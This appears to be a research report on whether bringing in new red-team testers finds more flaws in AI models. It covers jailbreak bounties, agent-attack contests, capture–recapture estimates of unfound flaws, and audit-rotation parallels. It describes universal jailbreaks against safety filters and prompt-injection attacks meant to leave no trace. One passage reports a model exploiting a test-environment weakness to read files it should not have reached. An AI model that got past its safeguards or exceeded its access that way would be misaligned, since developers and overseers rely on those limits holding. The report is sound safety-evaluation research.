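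The spread in skill also gives a developer a reason not to rotate testers, because the one who leaves may be among the few who find many flaws. Suppose a veteran finds ten flaws in a round, eight of them already known to the developer, while a newcomer finds five, two of them known. The newcomer has added three flaws and the veteran two. If the newcomer had found only two flaws in total, the developer would have done at least as well to keep the veteran. The useful measure is how many previously unreported flaws each tester finds, which can't be read from a success rate.

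This matters more now that software can do much of the attacking. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model trained to attack other models. On scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, its attacks succeeded substantially more often on average than the human ones, reversing what Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 with older automated methods. The paper adds that the model isn't universally better than people. For a developer that already has an attacker like this, a new human tester's success rate matters less than before, and their ability to find attacks that the software doesn't generate matters more.

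### Background and instructions

Some developers recruit testers from different backgrounds to try to find different flaws. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google tested whether this works for hateful and stereotyping answers. They had 225 people attack a chatbot in 8,360 conversations. A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by combining a rule to break, a level of aggression, a type of use and, where relevant, a group of people for the model to malign. Members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks on it, and other testers did the rest.

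Members of the targeted group got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and non-members in 29%, a difference that could easily be chance. Group membership had a clearer effect on how people rated the finished conversations. Members said the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, against about 40% for non-members. A team without members of the group would have recorded fewer failures from the same transcripts.

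The similar success rates don't show whether the two groups found the same flaws, because both could succeed about a quarter of the time with different attacks. All the testers lived in the United States and worked in English, so the experiment covered a fairly narrow range of backgrounds.

Weidinger and colleagues also compared their conversations with those from Anthropic's crowd and from a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each, added others that real users had flagged because a model behaved badly, and sorted them all into 20 themes. The table gives the counts for five themes.

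| Theme | Anthropic's crowd | DEF CON contest | STAR testers | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| Gender and racial bias | 140 | 45 | 1,013 | 65 |
| Passwords and account security | 9 | 476 | 10 | 83 |
| Mathematics | 7 | 359 | 1 | 70 |
| Advice and recommendations | 20 | 16 | 52 | 954 |

Three groups of testers focused on largely different areas, but they also had different instructions and attacked different models, so this is weaker support for changing testers than it first appears. The STAR testers concentrated on bias because they were instructed to, which suggests that a developer can give its standing team new assignments as a cheaper alternative to rotation. The other two groups had freer instructions and still clustered in certain areas, so freedom to explore doesn't guarantee variety.

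The last row shows a gap in all three groups' testing. Advice and recommendations accounted for about 30% of the conversations that real users flagged, but less than 2% of any red team's work.

### Languages and places

Changing a tester's instructions won't let them test in a language they don't speak. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes MM-ART, an automated tool by Singhania and colleagues that attacks models through long conversations in several languages, and concludes that single-message tests in English substantially underestimate a model's weaknesses. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) cites 2025 research that found models were about 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English than at the first turn, and up to 195% more vulnerable when the attack combined several turns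 with another language.

MM-ART is automated, so its results support testing in more languages but not necessarily hiring more people. A developer might keep its current team and translate its English attacks. Translation is not enough for some harms, however. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) argues that disinformation is one of them, because false claims vary by culture as well as by language.

*Going PLACES* (2026) describes an exercise in which people in the Global South attacked image generators using any mix of languages they preferred. One prompt, otherwise in English, asked for a group of "dabbobi" (animals) on a ranch in Janguza, in Kano State, Nigeria. Many people in formerly colonised countries mix languages like this every day, and models often fail to interpret or moderate such prompts correctly. A standing team of English speakers would be unlikely to write them.

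In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups each attacked a model for about 45 minutes. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded. This high success rate alone is not enough to establish that other testers would have missed the same failures. Participants also reported high effort and found the work emotionally taxing.

The evidence on language is the best reason so far to expect new testers to find new flaws, because the old testers' limits are so clear. But qualified people are hard to find. They are particularly scarce for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, according to the African languages paper. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) lists how to adapt red teaming to other languages and cultures as an open question, and Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance is one attempt to do this.

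### Estimating what both teams missed

If two teams attack the same model separately, the overlap between their findings can help a developer estimate how many flaws both teams missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch another batch. If few fish in the second batch have marks, the lake probably holds many more.

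Suppose team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and 6 of these are the same. Team A had already found 6 of team B's 15 flaws, or 40%. If team B's findings are a fair sample of all the flaws, then team A found about 40% of them all, so the total is about 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. The usual formula gives the same result:

estimated total = (A's finds × B's finds) ÷ shared finds = 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

Together the teams know of 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 flaws, so about 21 remain.

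The method has long been used in software. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on counting links inside a computer-checked proof, traces it to Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects that each software inspector found as one catch. The paper uses the Chapman estimate, a version that adjusts for small numbers. For the two red teams, it gives (21 × 16 ÷ 7) − 1 = 47 flaws in total. With numbers this small, the standard error is about 10, so there could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to nearly 40 flaws left to find. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates, but few developers have four separate teams attack one version.

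A larger problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the model has 100 flaws, 10 easy and 90 hard. Team A finds 8 of the easy ones and 12 of the hard ones, while team B finds 6 easy and 9 hard. If the teams work independently, the expected overlap is 10 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 4.8 easy flaws and 90 × (12/90) × (9/90) = 1.2 hard ones, or 6 in total. The developer sees the same figures as before, 20, 15 and 6, and again estimates a total of 50. But 71 flaws remain unfound instead of 21, and nearly all of them are hard to find.

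The estimate is too low because the overlap comes mostly from easy flaws. Teams that have found most of the easy flaws therefore appear to have found much of the total. Some browser flaws are rediscovered quickly, which suggests that this is a realistic worry.

Better models can help estimate the total number of flaws. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) distinguishes four kinds, according to whether they allow bugs to differ in difficulty and testers to differ in skill. In its worked example, six batches of reports contain 12 different bugs, and the model predicts a total of 24. But no formula can count flaws that none of the teams had any chance of finding. For example, two English-speaking teams could find almost exactly the same flaws, but their results would not show how many flaws the AI model has in Yoruba.

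The teams also have to work independently. If team B reads team A's report and repeats its attacks, the overlap rises and the estimate falls, while avoiding those attacks has the opposite effect. If a developer assigns biology to one team and cybersecurity to the other, there may be no overlap, and the formula then divides by zero.

For the same reason, the method doesn't work on ordinary rotation. When a developer fixes team A's flaws before team B arrives, team B can't find them again. Low overlap would then be evidence of successful repairs, not of many hidden flaws. Both teams need to attack the same version, ideally before the developer has fixed anything. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture–recapture to the logs of AI agents, where the separate recorded events are much easier to count than jailbreaks.

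### When are two jailbreaks the same flaw?

A software bug can usually be traced to a specific place in the code. If two people crash a browser in different ways because of the same mistake, a developer can mark the second report as a duplicate. Atefi and colleagues relied on these marks to count rediscoveries. A jailbreak can't be traced to a line of code in a language model, so anyone counting rediscoveries has to choose which jailbreaks to treat as the same flaw.

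Dziemian and colleagues got very different numbers from the same contest attempts, depending on what they counted. They had 8,648 successful attacks after removing exact copies. They sorted all the attempts by method, using software and manual checking, and found 27 strategies. They also looked for almost identical texts that worked across several scenarios, and found the five groups described above.

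A developer could also count flaws by outcome, recording only whether anyone got the model to do each forbidden thing. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. They succeeded more than 62,000 times and made every model fail on every target behaviour. Counted this way, a second group could not have found any new flaws, even with hundreds of new attacks.

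For planning repairs, it is most useful to say that two attacks exploit the same flaw if one fix stops both. This is close to an attack family in the hundred-family example. But the number of flaws then depends on the fix, because a broad fix counts attacks as one flaw that a narrower fix would count separately. The developer also can't count the flaws until after the repair.

Even judging whether an attack worked can be difficult. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models and found that some failed the second time. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate how far the attacker had succeeded in 1,000 of the attacks on Anthropic's early models. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on the five-point rating and 0.49 when the researchers reduced it to yes or no, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

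These choices can change the estimate of how many flaws remain by a factor of ten or more. In the table, the two teams' totals stay at 20 and 15, and only the number of matches the reviewers accept changes.

| How reviewers match the attacks | Shared flaws | Known flaws | Estimated total | Estimated flaws remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly, by wording | 3 | 32 | 100 | 68 |
| By method | 6 | 29 | 50 | 21 |
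| Loosely, by type of harm | 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |

In practice, loose matching would also merge some attacks within each team, which would change the totals. A developer that wants to compare overlap between rounds should therefore write down its matching rule before the teams start, and have it applied by people who don't know which team sent which attack.

### More testers or new testers?

When a developer adds ten newcomers to a team of ten, it gets new ideas but also twice as many hours of work. If the enlarged team finds more flaws, the extra hours may be the whole reason. The HackerOne result that programmes with more people have more finds doesn't separate these two effects, and neither do the contest results. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. They found no clear relationship between the number of people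 who attacked a model and their success rate, although most of the models had a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160.

To isolate the benefit of new testers, a developer would have to keep the amount of work the same. It could give ten veterans a second week on a model, give ten newcomers a week on the same version, and compare how many previously unreported flaws each group found. The veterans might do well because they already know the system and have had time to think, or they might mostly repeat what they did the first time.

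The contest's most successful attack gives a sense of what is at stake. One person out of 464 contributed it. Suppose that nobody else would have thought of it, and that a developer picks its testers at random from the same 464 people:

- A team of 20 has a 4.3% chance of including that person. If the same 20 return for five rounds, the chance is still 4.3%.
- Five different teams of 20, one per round, have a 21.6% chance between them by the end of the fifth round.
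- A single team of 100 has the same 21.6% chance in the first round.

In this example, rotation has no advantage over a large team, because both bring in 100 different people. The large team is quicker, which matters if the attack would otherwise go unnoticed through four releases. Rotation is better when a developer can afford only 20 testers at a time, or can give only 20 people at a time the access they need. An open contest can admit all 464 at once, but only to models and information the developer is willing to show strangers.

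A real developer would probably invite back the testers who did best last time rather than pick at random, which makes sense if it needs skilled testers. But a tester with a single unusual idea may have an otherwise ordinary record, so a developer that ranks testers by number of successes would have little reason to invite them.

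## Which AI programmes have brought in new testers, and what did they find?

Developers have several times let new people attack a system that others had already tested, and some of the newcomers found serious failures. But the system, the pay or the rules usually changed too, so it is hard to tell how many of those failures were found because the testers were new. Developers also rarely publish how many of their testers are new.

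### Who tests for the large developers

OpenAI started recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, it chose 41 people and gave them access to early versions of the model and later versions with unfinished safeguards, so the same people could attack it before and after fixes.

OpenAI now also relies on specialist organisations. For GPT-5, outside groups assessed long-running autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. OpenAI stresses the value of "sustained relationships" and wants a varied group of qualified organisations to assess its models regularly. This favours keeping testers over replacing them, though a growing group would also bring in new ones. OpenAI's network of individual red teamers allows more turnover. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*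 notes that OpenAI can choose different members for each project but is not required to use new ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, reports that the company still ran most evaluations itself. Outside evaluators also tested versions with safety training, without it, or both. One of them was METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own. Its findings agreed with Anthropic's view that the model poses a low risk of automating AI research. Another outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident low-severity. UK AISI did not take part this time.

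Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The company reviews applications as they arrive, so new people can join at any time, and members can keep submitting reports for as long as the programme runs.

New testers do not always bring new attacks. In 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts who tested whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. The experts could recognise dangerous answers that others might miss, but because Anthropic taught them how to jailbreak the model, their attacks probably resembled ones it already knew.

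Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have reached outside testers through public contests run by the security company Gray Swan. Google DeepMind helped sponsor the 2025 contest on AI agents, and Meta and Amazon helped design scenarios for its successor. In its report on the Nova models, Amazon (2025) lists external red teaming alongside internal and automated red teaming.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all describe how outsiders join their programmes, but none limits how long a tester can stay. OpenAI's 2023 promise to look for new perspectives in later campaigns is still the closest thing to a stated rotation policy.

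### Microsoft's gifts and its specialists

Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance in July 2026. The programme has two parts, only one of which involves testing. In the first, according to Siva Kumar, Microsoft made unrestricted gifts of money to 18 university labs on six continents. Microsoft says it does not want to steer the research towards its products or ask for set deliverables. One recipient, the Alignment Research Group at New York University, got $25,000 for its existing work on the long-term effects of highly capable language models, according to NYU (2026).

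The 18 labs may discover attacks that Microsoft's testers later use, and independent research is worth funding anyway, but a gift like this does not make them new red teams. The second part of the alliance would bring in new testers in the full sense, through a network of specialists who will attack Microsoft's systems where its own staff lack a language, a technical field or knowledge of a region. Microsoft has not announced how many specialists there are, how long they will serve or what they have found.

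An older Microsoft exercise did produce new findings in a second round. In late 2022, more than 20 specialists from across the company explored GPT-4 before Microsoft had added any safeguards. More than 50 then attacked Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product built on it, in weekly sprints. They started with a list of risks from the first round and found a series of new ones. However, the new risks could have come from using a larger team or from testing a finished product instead of a bare model. Both teams were also Microsoft staff. Microsoft concluded that developers should test both the model and the product.

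### Anthropic's filters under attack

Anthropic has published far more detail about the rounds of attack on its Constitutional Classifiers, AI filters that block questions and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples that it generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

Anthropic's first large round was an invited bounty. When Anthropic announced it, the company said it had already run a smaller invite-only bounty on its released models, so some participants may have worked for it before. Anthropic received 800 applications, invited 405 people and later counted about 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Participants had to find one method that got answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded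 model would give.

None of the 113 reports achieved this. Anthropic also combined each person's reports, in case someone had succeeded with several methods. By a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best participant answered six of the ten questions.

*Constitutional Classifiers* adds that one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let participants read a little more text after the filter had flagged an answer. Anthropic reasonably did not count this as a failure of the filters, but an attacker could still have used the error. So whether the round found "nothing" depends on whether the target was the filter or the whole system.

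The filters in this round were also too strict for a real product, since they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then built a lighter version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and in February 2025 it invited the public to attack it. The filters held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh, four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

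The table sets out the two rounds, using figures from the paper and from Anthropic's web page on *Constitutional Classifiers*.

| | Invited bounty, 2024 | Public demonstration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | 405 people, chosen from 800 applicants | Anyone |
| Participants counted | About 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours of attack | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
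| Length | Two months | One week |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | Automatic grading during the test |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline |

The public spent about as long on the attack as the invited testers, or less, so extra hours can't explain the difference. The prizes were also fairly similar. Anthropic counted participants differently in the two rounds, which makes the group sizes hard to compare, though the public group appears larger. The 339 people counted in the demonstration are those who passed the first question, and many others may have tried and failed.

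The change in the filters is probably the best explanation. A system that refuses nearly half of all ordinary requests should be harder to attack than one that refuses hardly any extra. Automatic grading also helped the testers, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a real attacker would have to test a dangerous recipe to learn whether it was right. New people may also have mattered, but Anthropic has not said how many of the testers had taken part in the bounty, so we can't separate the newcomers' contribution from the other factors.

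The demonstration does show the value of live attackers. Before it opened, Anthropic tested the updated filters against 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, and only 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the filters. No single technique in that test got answers to every question, and *Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as a sign that the new filters also stopped universal jailbreaks. A week after the demonstration opened, the public had found a universal jailbreak. Any capable human team, including the old one, might have done the same.

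### Later rounds, with old and new testers together

In May 2025, Anthropic opened another bounty, this time on updated filters guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), it began with researchers from the earlier programme and invited others to apply. When it ended, the participants moved on to a programme for Claude Opus 4, which also accepted new applicants. This is the clearest published example of a developer adding new testers to a standing team so that both work on the same system.

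A follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), gives results for four successive versions of the filters. It calls an attack high-risk if the attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In the table, a universal jailbreak is an attack that gets answers to all eight.

| Version of the filters | Model guarded | Queries by testers | High-risk finds | Finds per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
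|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter second | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None |
| Version for everyday use | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None |

The top row is probably the May 2025 bounty, because both involved Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Testers in that bounty found four universal jailbreaks, while those in the first had found none. But the filters were much less strict than the 2024 prototype, the top prize had risen from $15,000 to $25,000, and testers had to get answers to eight questions instead of ten. Some of the testers were new and others were returning, and Anthropic has not said which of them found the jailbreaks.

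The rates further down suggest that the filters improved, but they rest on very few finds. At the first version's rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to turn up about 3.7 high-risk attacks, and if finds were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of one or none. Automation can also distort a per-query rate. In the last round, testers sent about 114 queries per estimated hour of work, so some were probably running scripts. If more testers did so, finds per thousand queries could fall even if the filters were no better.

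Anthropic also changed the rules before the third round. It raised the top prize to $35,000 and paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones. It gave testers practice questions with the grading criteria and replaced four of the eight questions. In the 2024 bounty, more than 30 reports got past the easiest question and only four got past the hardest, so new questions alone could easily change the number of finds. Higher pay and more help should have produced more finds, but the rate did not change. The third version may therefore have been harder to beat than the second, or the lower rewards for narrow attacks may have discouraged people from reporting them.

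The closest thing to a comparison between two groups of testers is in a footnote to *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in the third version of the filters, but expert red teamers working outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools. This result is consistent with the case for rotating testers.

However, the footnote doesn't identify the experts, give their hours or indicate whether they were new to Anthropic. The paper thanks UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, for testing various versions, and UK AISI had attacked earlier prototypes. If the experts came from UK AISI, they may have succeeded because of that earlier experience. Their tools could also explain the result. The footnote does show that 569,000 queries from one group, with large prizes on offer, were not enough to establish that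 a system had no universal jailbreak.

Anthropic also guarded against overfitting to its testers. It compared some of its newer filters on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work had never been used in training. Geva and colleagues similarly advise having different people write the training examples and the test. Developers can do this without removing anyone from the programme, by keeping some testers' work out of the training data. However, the attacks predated the new filters, so the comparison couldn't show what those testers would have tried against them.

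### A disputed find after release

Once a developer releases a model, anyone can attack it, so the public becomes a kind of new red team with no time limit. SecurityWeek reported that Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 after what Anthropic called extensive internal and external red teaming. Value the Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model* puts the outside bounty work at more than 1,000 hours, with no universal bypass found. Within days of the release, people outside the programme claimed to have jailbroken the model, but Anthropic disputed this.

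A disputed claim is poor evidence that the earlier testers missed something. Even if the claim was correct, the public outnumbered those testers, and people who fail to break a model seldom announce it. After redeploying the model, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. This at least gives people who claim to have found a jailbreak somewhere to submit their evidence, and lets Anthropic judge it by a stated standard.

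### Gray Swan's recurring contests

Open contests bring in new testers without anyone choosing them. Gray Swan launched its contest platform, the Arena, in September 2024. Kahn reports that in the Arena's first competition, some models failed within minutes, and clever participants could usually jailbreak even the stronger ones within about a day.

The contest on AI agents ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, and offered $171,800 in prizes. Its sponsors included UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gray Swan added new tasks and new agent abilities in each of the four weeks, and some of the 22 models had not yet been released. Participants made every model fail at every task, so they found further failures in models that developers had already tested. But they made 1.8 million attempts, far more than an ordinary red team can make, and the organisers did not report how many participants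 had attacked these developers' models before.

The prizes also affected what people looked for. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes rewards for total successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. The reward for being first pays for something new, but a reward for total successes can encourage people to reuse one good attack wherever it works.

Many of the attacks also worked on models other than the ones they were first used against. Gray Swan chose 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that were not in the contest. Most of the models failed nearly all the tasks within 10 to 100 queries. One developer's testers can therefore find flaws that matter to another developer, and a company could get some of the benefit of new testers just by receiving attacks that other people have found.

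The successor contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe offered $40,000 in prizes. The tasks were harder in one respect, because an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the model's final answer to the user. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 main scenarios, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all of them. The contests can't show whether the strongest models had improved since the spring or the new crowd was weaker, because the models, tasks, prizes and people all changed.

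The two contests' headline success rates are easy to misread because they use different denominators. The agent contest reported an overall rate of 12.7%, but it divided successes by user sessions. Dividing its 62,000 successes by attempts gives about 3.4%. The second contest used attempts, and its overall rate works out at about 3.2%. The published rates suggest a large improvement, but most of it comes from the choice of denominator.

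Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A newcomer's record on models that are easy to attack may therefore be a poor guide to what they will add on a harder one. A developer that wants to know whether new testers help should count what they find on its strongest system.

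Gray Swan has since turned the contest into a series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists runs in late 2025, early 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. The plan was to use new scenarios and the latest models each time, which keeps the contest relevant but makes it harder to compare one group of participants with the next. Because entry is open, the participants can change from run to run, but nobody controls the turnover, and the published results don't separate first-timers from regulars.

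The latest and largest contest, which Kahn reported on October 20, 2026, had $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. New scenarios came out each week until November 2. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack leading models has shrunk, because attacking an AI agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The community has stayed at about 15,000 people, which Fredrikson said took a lot of work.

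If capable testers are getting scarcer, a developer that wants new ones every time may have to help train them. The relaunched Arena has beginner challenges, certificates, and a way for top performers to join Gray Swan's paid testing for clients. It also runs private contests for developers, sometimes on models without safeguards, in which vetted testers sign confidentiality agreements. The Arena should increase the supply of new testers, but if they all learn on the same beginner challenges, they may also learn many of the same attacks, and replacing one graduate with another would then add less.

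### What can an outsider check?

To judge whether new testers helped, a reader would need to know how many there were, how many had tested before, how long they worked, what counted as a success and what had changed in the system. *Constitutional Classifiers* provides most of this for the first bounty. It gives a range for the hours, defines an active participant and describes the test's limits, including the high refusal rate and weaknesses in the grading. The Gray Swan papers give attempts and participants but not hours. None of these papers counts returning testers, but HackerOne and Gray Swan probably have the data because both require accounts.

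The terms of Anthropic's bounty programme make it hard for outsiders to work out how much its membership changes. Members may reveal that they take part, but they may not identify other participants, share the test questions or publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. There are good reasons to keep a method for extracting weapons information secret, but Anthropic could publish the rate of membership change as a single number without helping an attacker.

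OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors also require them to get its approval before publishing their reports, which it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy. Its standard terms treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI has allowed several groups to publish, including METR and Apollo Research, so readers can sometimes compare an assessor's account with OpenAI's own summary.

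Gray Swan shares more, though mainly with governments. It gave UK AISI and CAISI the full data from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, and gave each developer the attacks on its own models. It gave the public the testing software and 95 successful attacks on one open model. Either institute could check whether a jailbreak worked, and perhaps how often the same people found them. These attacks become less useful as a test once a developer has trained on them.

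Released models are easier to check because outsiders can run their own tests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used four families of automated attack on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The same five AI judges reviewed every apparent success on all three models, and at least four had to agree. Using the same judges avoids one of the problems with comparing Anthropic's own rounds. But because the attacks were automated, the study can't show what different people would find.

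A shared measure of severity would also help. Anthropic has drafted one for cybersecurity jailbreaks, with five levels from 0 to 4. The level depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. With this scale, Anthropic could report in its system card for Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak at the critical level, which is more precise than saying the model had passed red teaming.

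The scale measures danger, so it would be a poor measure of what a new tester adds. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability because few attackers will find it, but it may be the kind of flaw a standing team has missed. Scores also change over time, so two teams that worked a year apart could find equally clever attacks and get very different scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software vulnerability. This would have been serious in December 2021, but the same jailbreak would now score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

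### New testers against returning ones

None of these programmes has published a direct comparison of a rotating team with a fixed one. The May 2025 bounty could provide a rough comparison, since returning and new testers attacked the same system under the same rules. Anthropic would only need to count the queries and high-risk finds separately for each group.

A single bounty would be unlikely to show whether the newcomers or the veterans were better, although several rounds reported in the same way might. For example, the newcomers might have made nine of the 13 high-risk finds on the Claude 3.7 Sonnet filters and the veterans four, assuming that all 13 came from that bounty and each group sent half the queries. If the groups were equally good and the finds were independent, a split at least that uneven in either direction would still happen about 27% of the time. Selection could also affect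 the comparison, because the returning veterans were volunteers who probably included some of the best from the first programme, while Anthropic selected the newcomers for their experience.

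## Where is rotation already required, and did it improve the work?

Forced rotation has its longest record in financial auditing, and researchers have measured its effects there many times. A company usually chooses and pays the auditor who checks whether its accounts are accurate, much as AI developers choose and often pay their testers. The European Union also makes large banks bring in outsiders to attack their computer systems, under rules that resemble rotation but work differently.

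### How long an auditor may stay

At an audit firm, a senior member called the lead partner runs each audit. The law can limit how long the lead partner or the whole firm works for the same client.

The United States requires individual audit partners to rotate, but not audit firms. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) traces the practice to the 1970s, when the accounting profession introduced it in response to congressional investigations. A lead partner could then stay with a client for up to seven years and return two years later. Congress tightened the limits in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron went bankrupt and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. The lead partner and the review partner, who checks the lead partner's work, must now leave after five consecutive years and stay away for another five.

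Supporters of the rule gave two reasons for it. Partners who have worked with the same managers for years may become too friendly with them, or less watchful. A successor, who never approved the old procedures, can also take a "fresh look" at them. The second reason is similar to the case for rotating red teams.

However, when the partner changes, the same firm still receives the fee. Arthur Andersen sold Enron consulting as well as audits. In *Outsider Oversight*, a paper on what AI auditing can learn from other fields, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note that many people partly blame Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client for accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. A new partner at Andersen would have had the same client to lose. The US rules deal with this problem mainly by other means, such as banning auditors from selling certain other services to their clients.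 The securities regulator's release on the new rules, the SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, covers these bans too.

The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), considered making companies change audit firms. According to Tysiac's *EU member states approve mandatory audit firm rotation*, a bipartisan vote in the House of Representatives in 2013 stalled the idea, and the regulator dropped it from its active agenda.

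The EU limits how long both an individual auditor and an audit firm can audit the same client. Banks, insurers and large listed companies have had to change audit firms periodically under a rule that took effect in 2016. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) justifies the limit by the "familiarity threat", the danger that auditors who know a client well will stop questioning it. Under a separate provision, if an auditor relies too heavily on one client's fees, the client's audit committee has to decide whether the auditor may continue. A time limit probably reduces this financial dependence too, since no firm can count on keeping a client forever.

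The table compares the limits. The European figures come from *Duration of the audit engagement* (2019), guidance by CEAOB, the committee of European audit supervisors.

| Rule | Who has to leave | Longest stay | Shortest absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lead and review partners | 5 years | 5 years |
| EU, for individuals | Key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| EU, for firms | The audit firm | 10 years | 4 years |

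EU member states can set shorter limits. They can also let an audit firm stay for up to 20 years if the company holds a public tender after the first ten, or up to 24 if the company appoints a second auditor to work alongside the first.

### Did new partners do better work?

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from China. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used records of audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Most researchers see only the published accounts, so they can't easily tell whether sound accounts reflect a good auditor or an honest company. Lennox and colleagues found better audits around mandatory partner changes, with more frequent adjustments in the outgoing partner's last year and the incoming partner's first.

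A fresh look could explain the second increase but not the first, which happened while the old partner was still in charge. Supporters of rotation also expect it to work as a kind of peer review, with partners taking more care because someone else will soon read their files. If red teamers behave the same way, a developer could benefit from rotation before any newcomer arrives, provided the veterans know that other people will attack the same model next and that somebody will compare the results.

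In the United States, Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014) found in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* that the quality of financial reporting was lower in a new partner's first two years than in the outgoing partner's last two, especially at larger clients. Outside the four biggest audit firms, the decline lasted at least three years. The choice of comparison may account for some of this, because if American partners also work unusually hard just before they leave, any successor will look worse beside them.

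Gipper and colleagues studied a much larger American sample, using confidential PCAOB records on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014. The sample included 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of them at the five-year limit. They examined nine measures of quality, including signs that managers had manipulated profits, corrections to published accounts, and faults that inspectors found in the audits. On average, eight of the nine had no relation to how long the partner had served. The sample was big enough to detect quite small effects, such as a yearly change in one measure of possible manipulation equal to 0.07% of a company's total assets.

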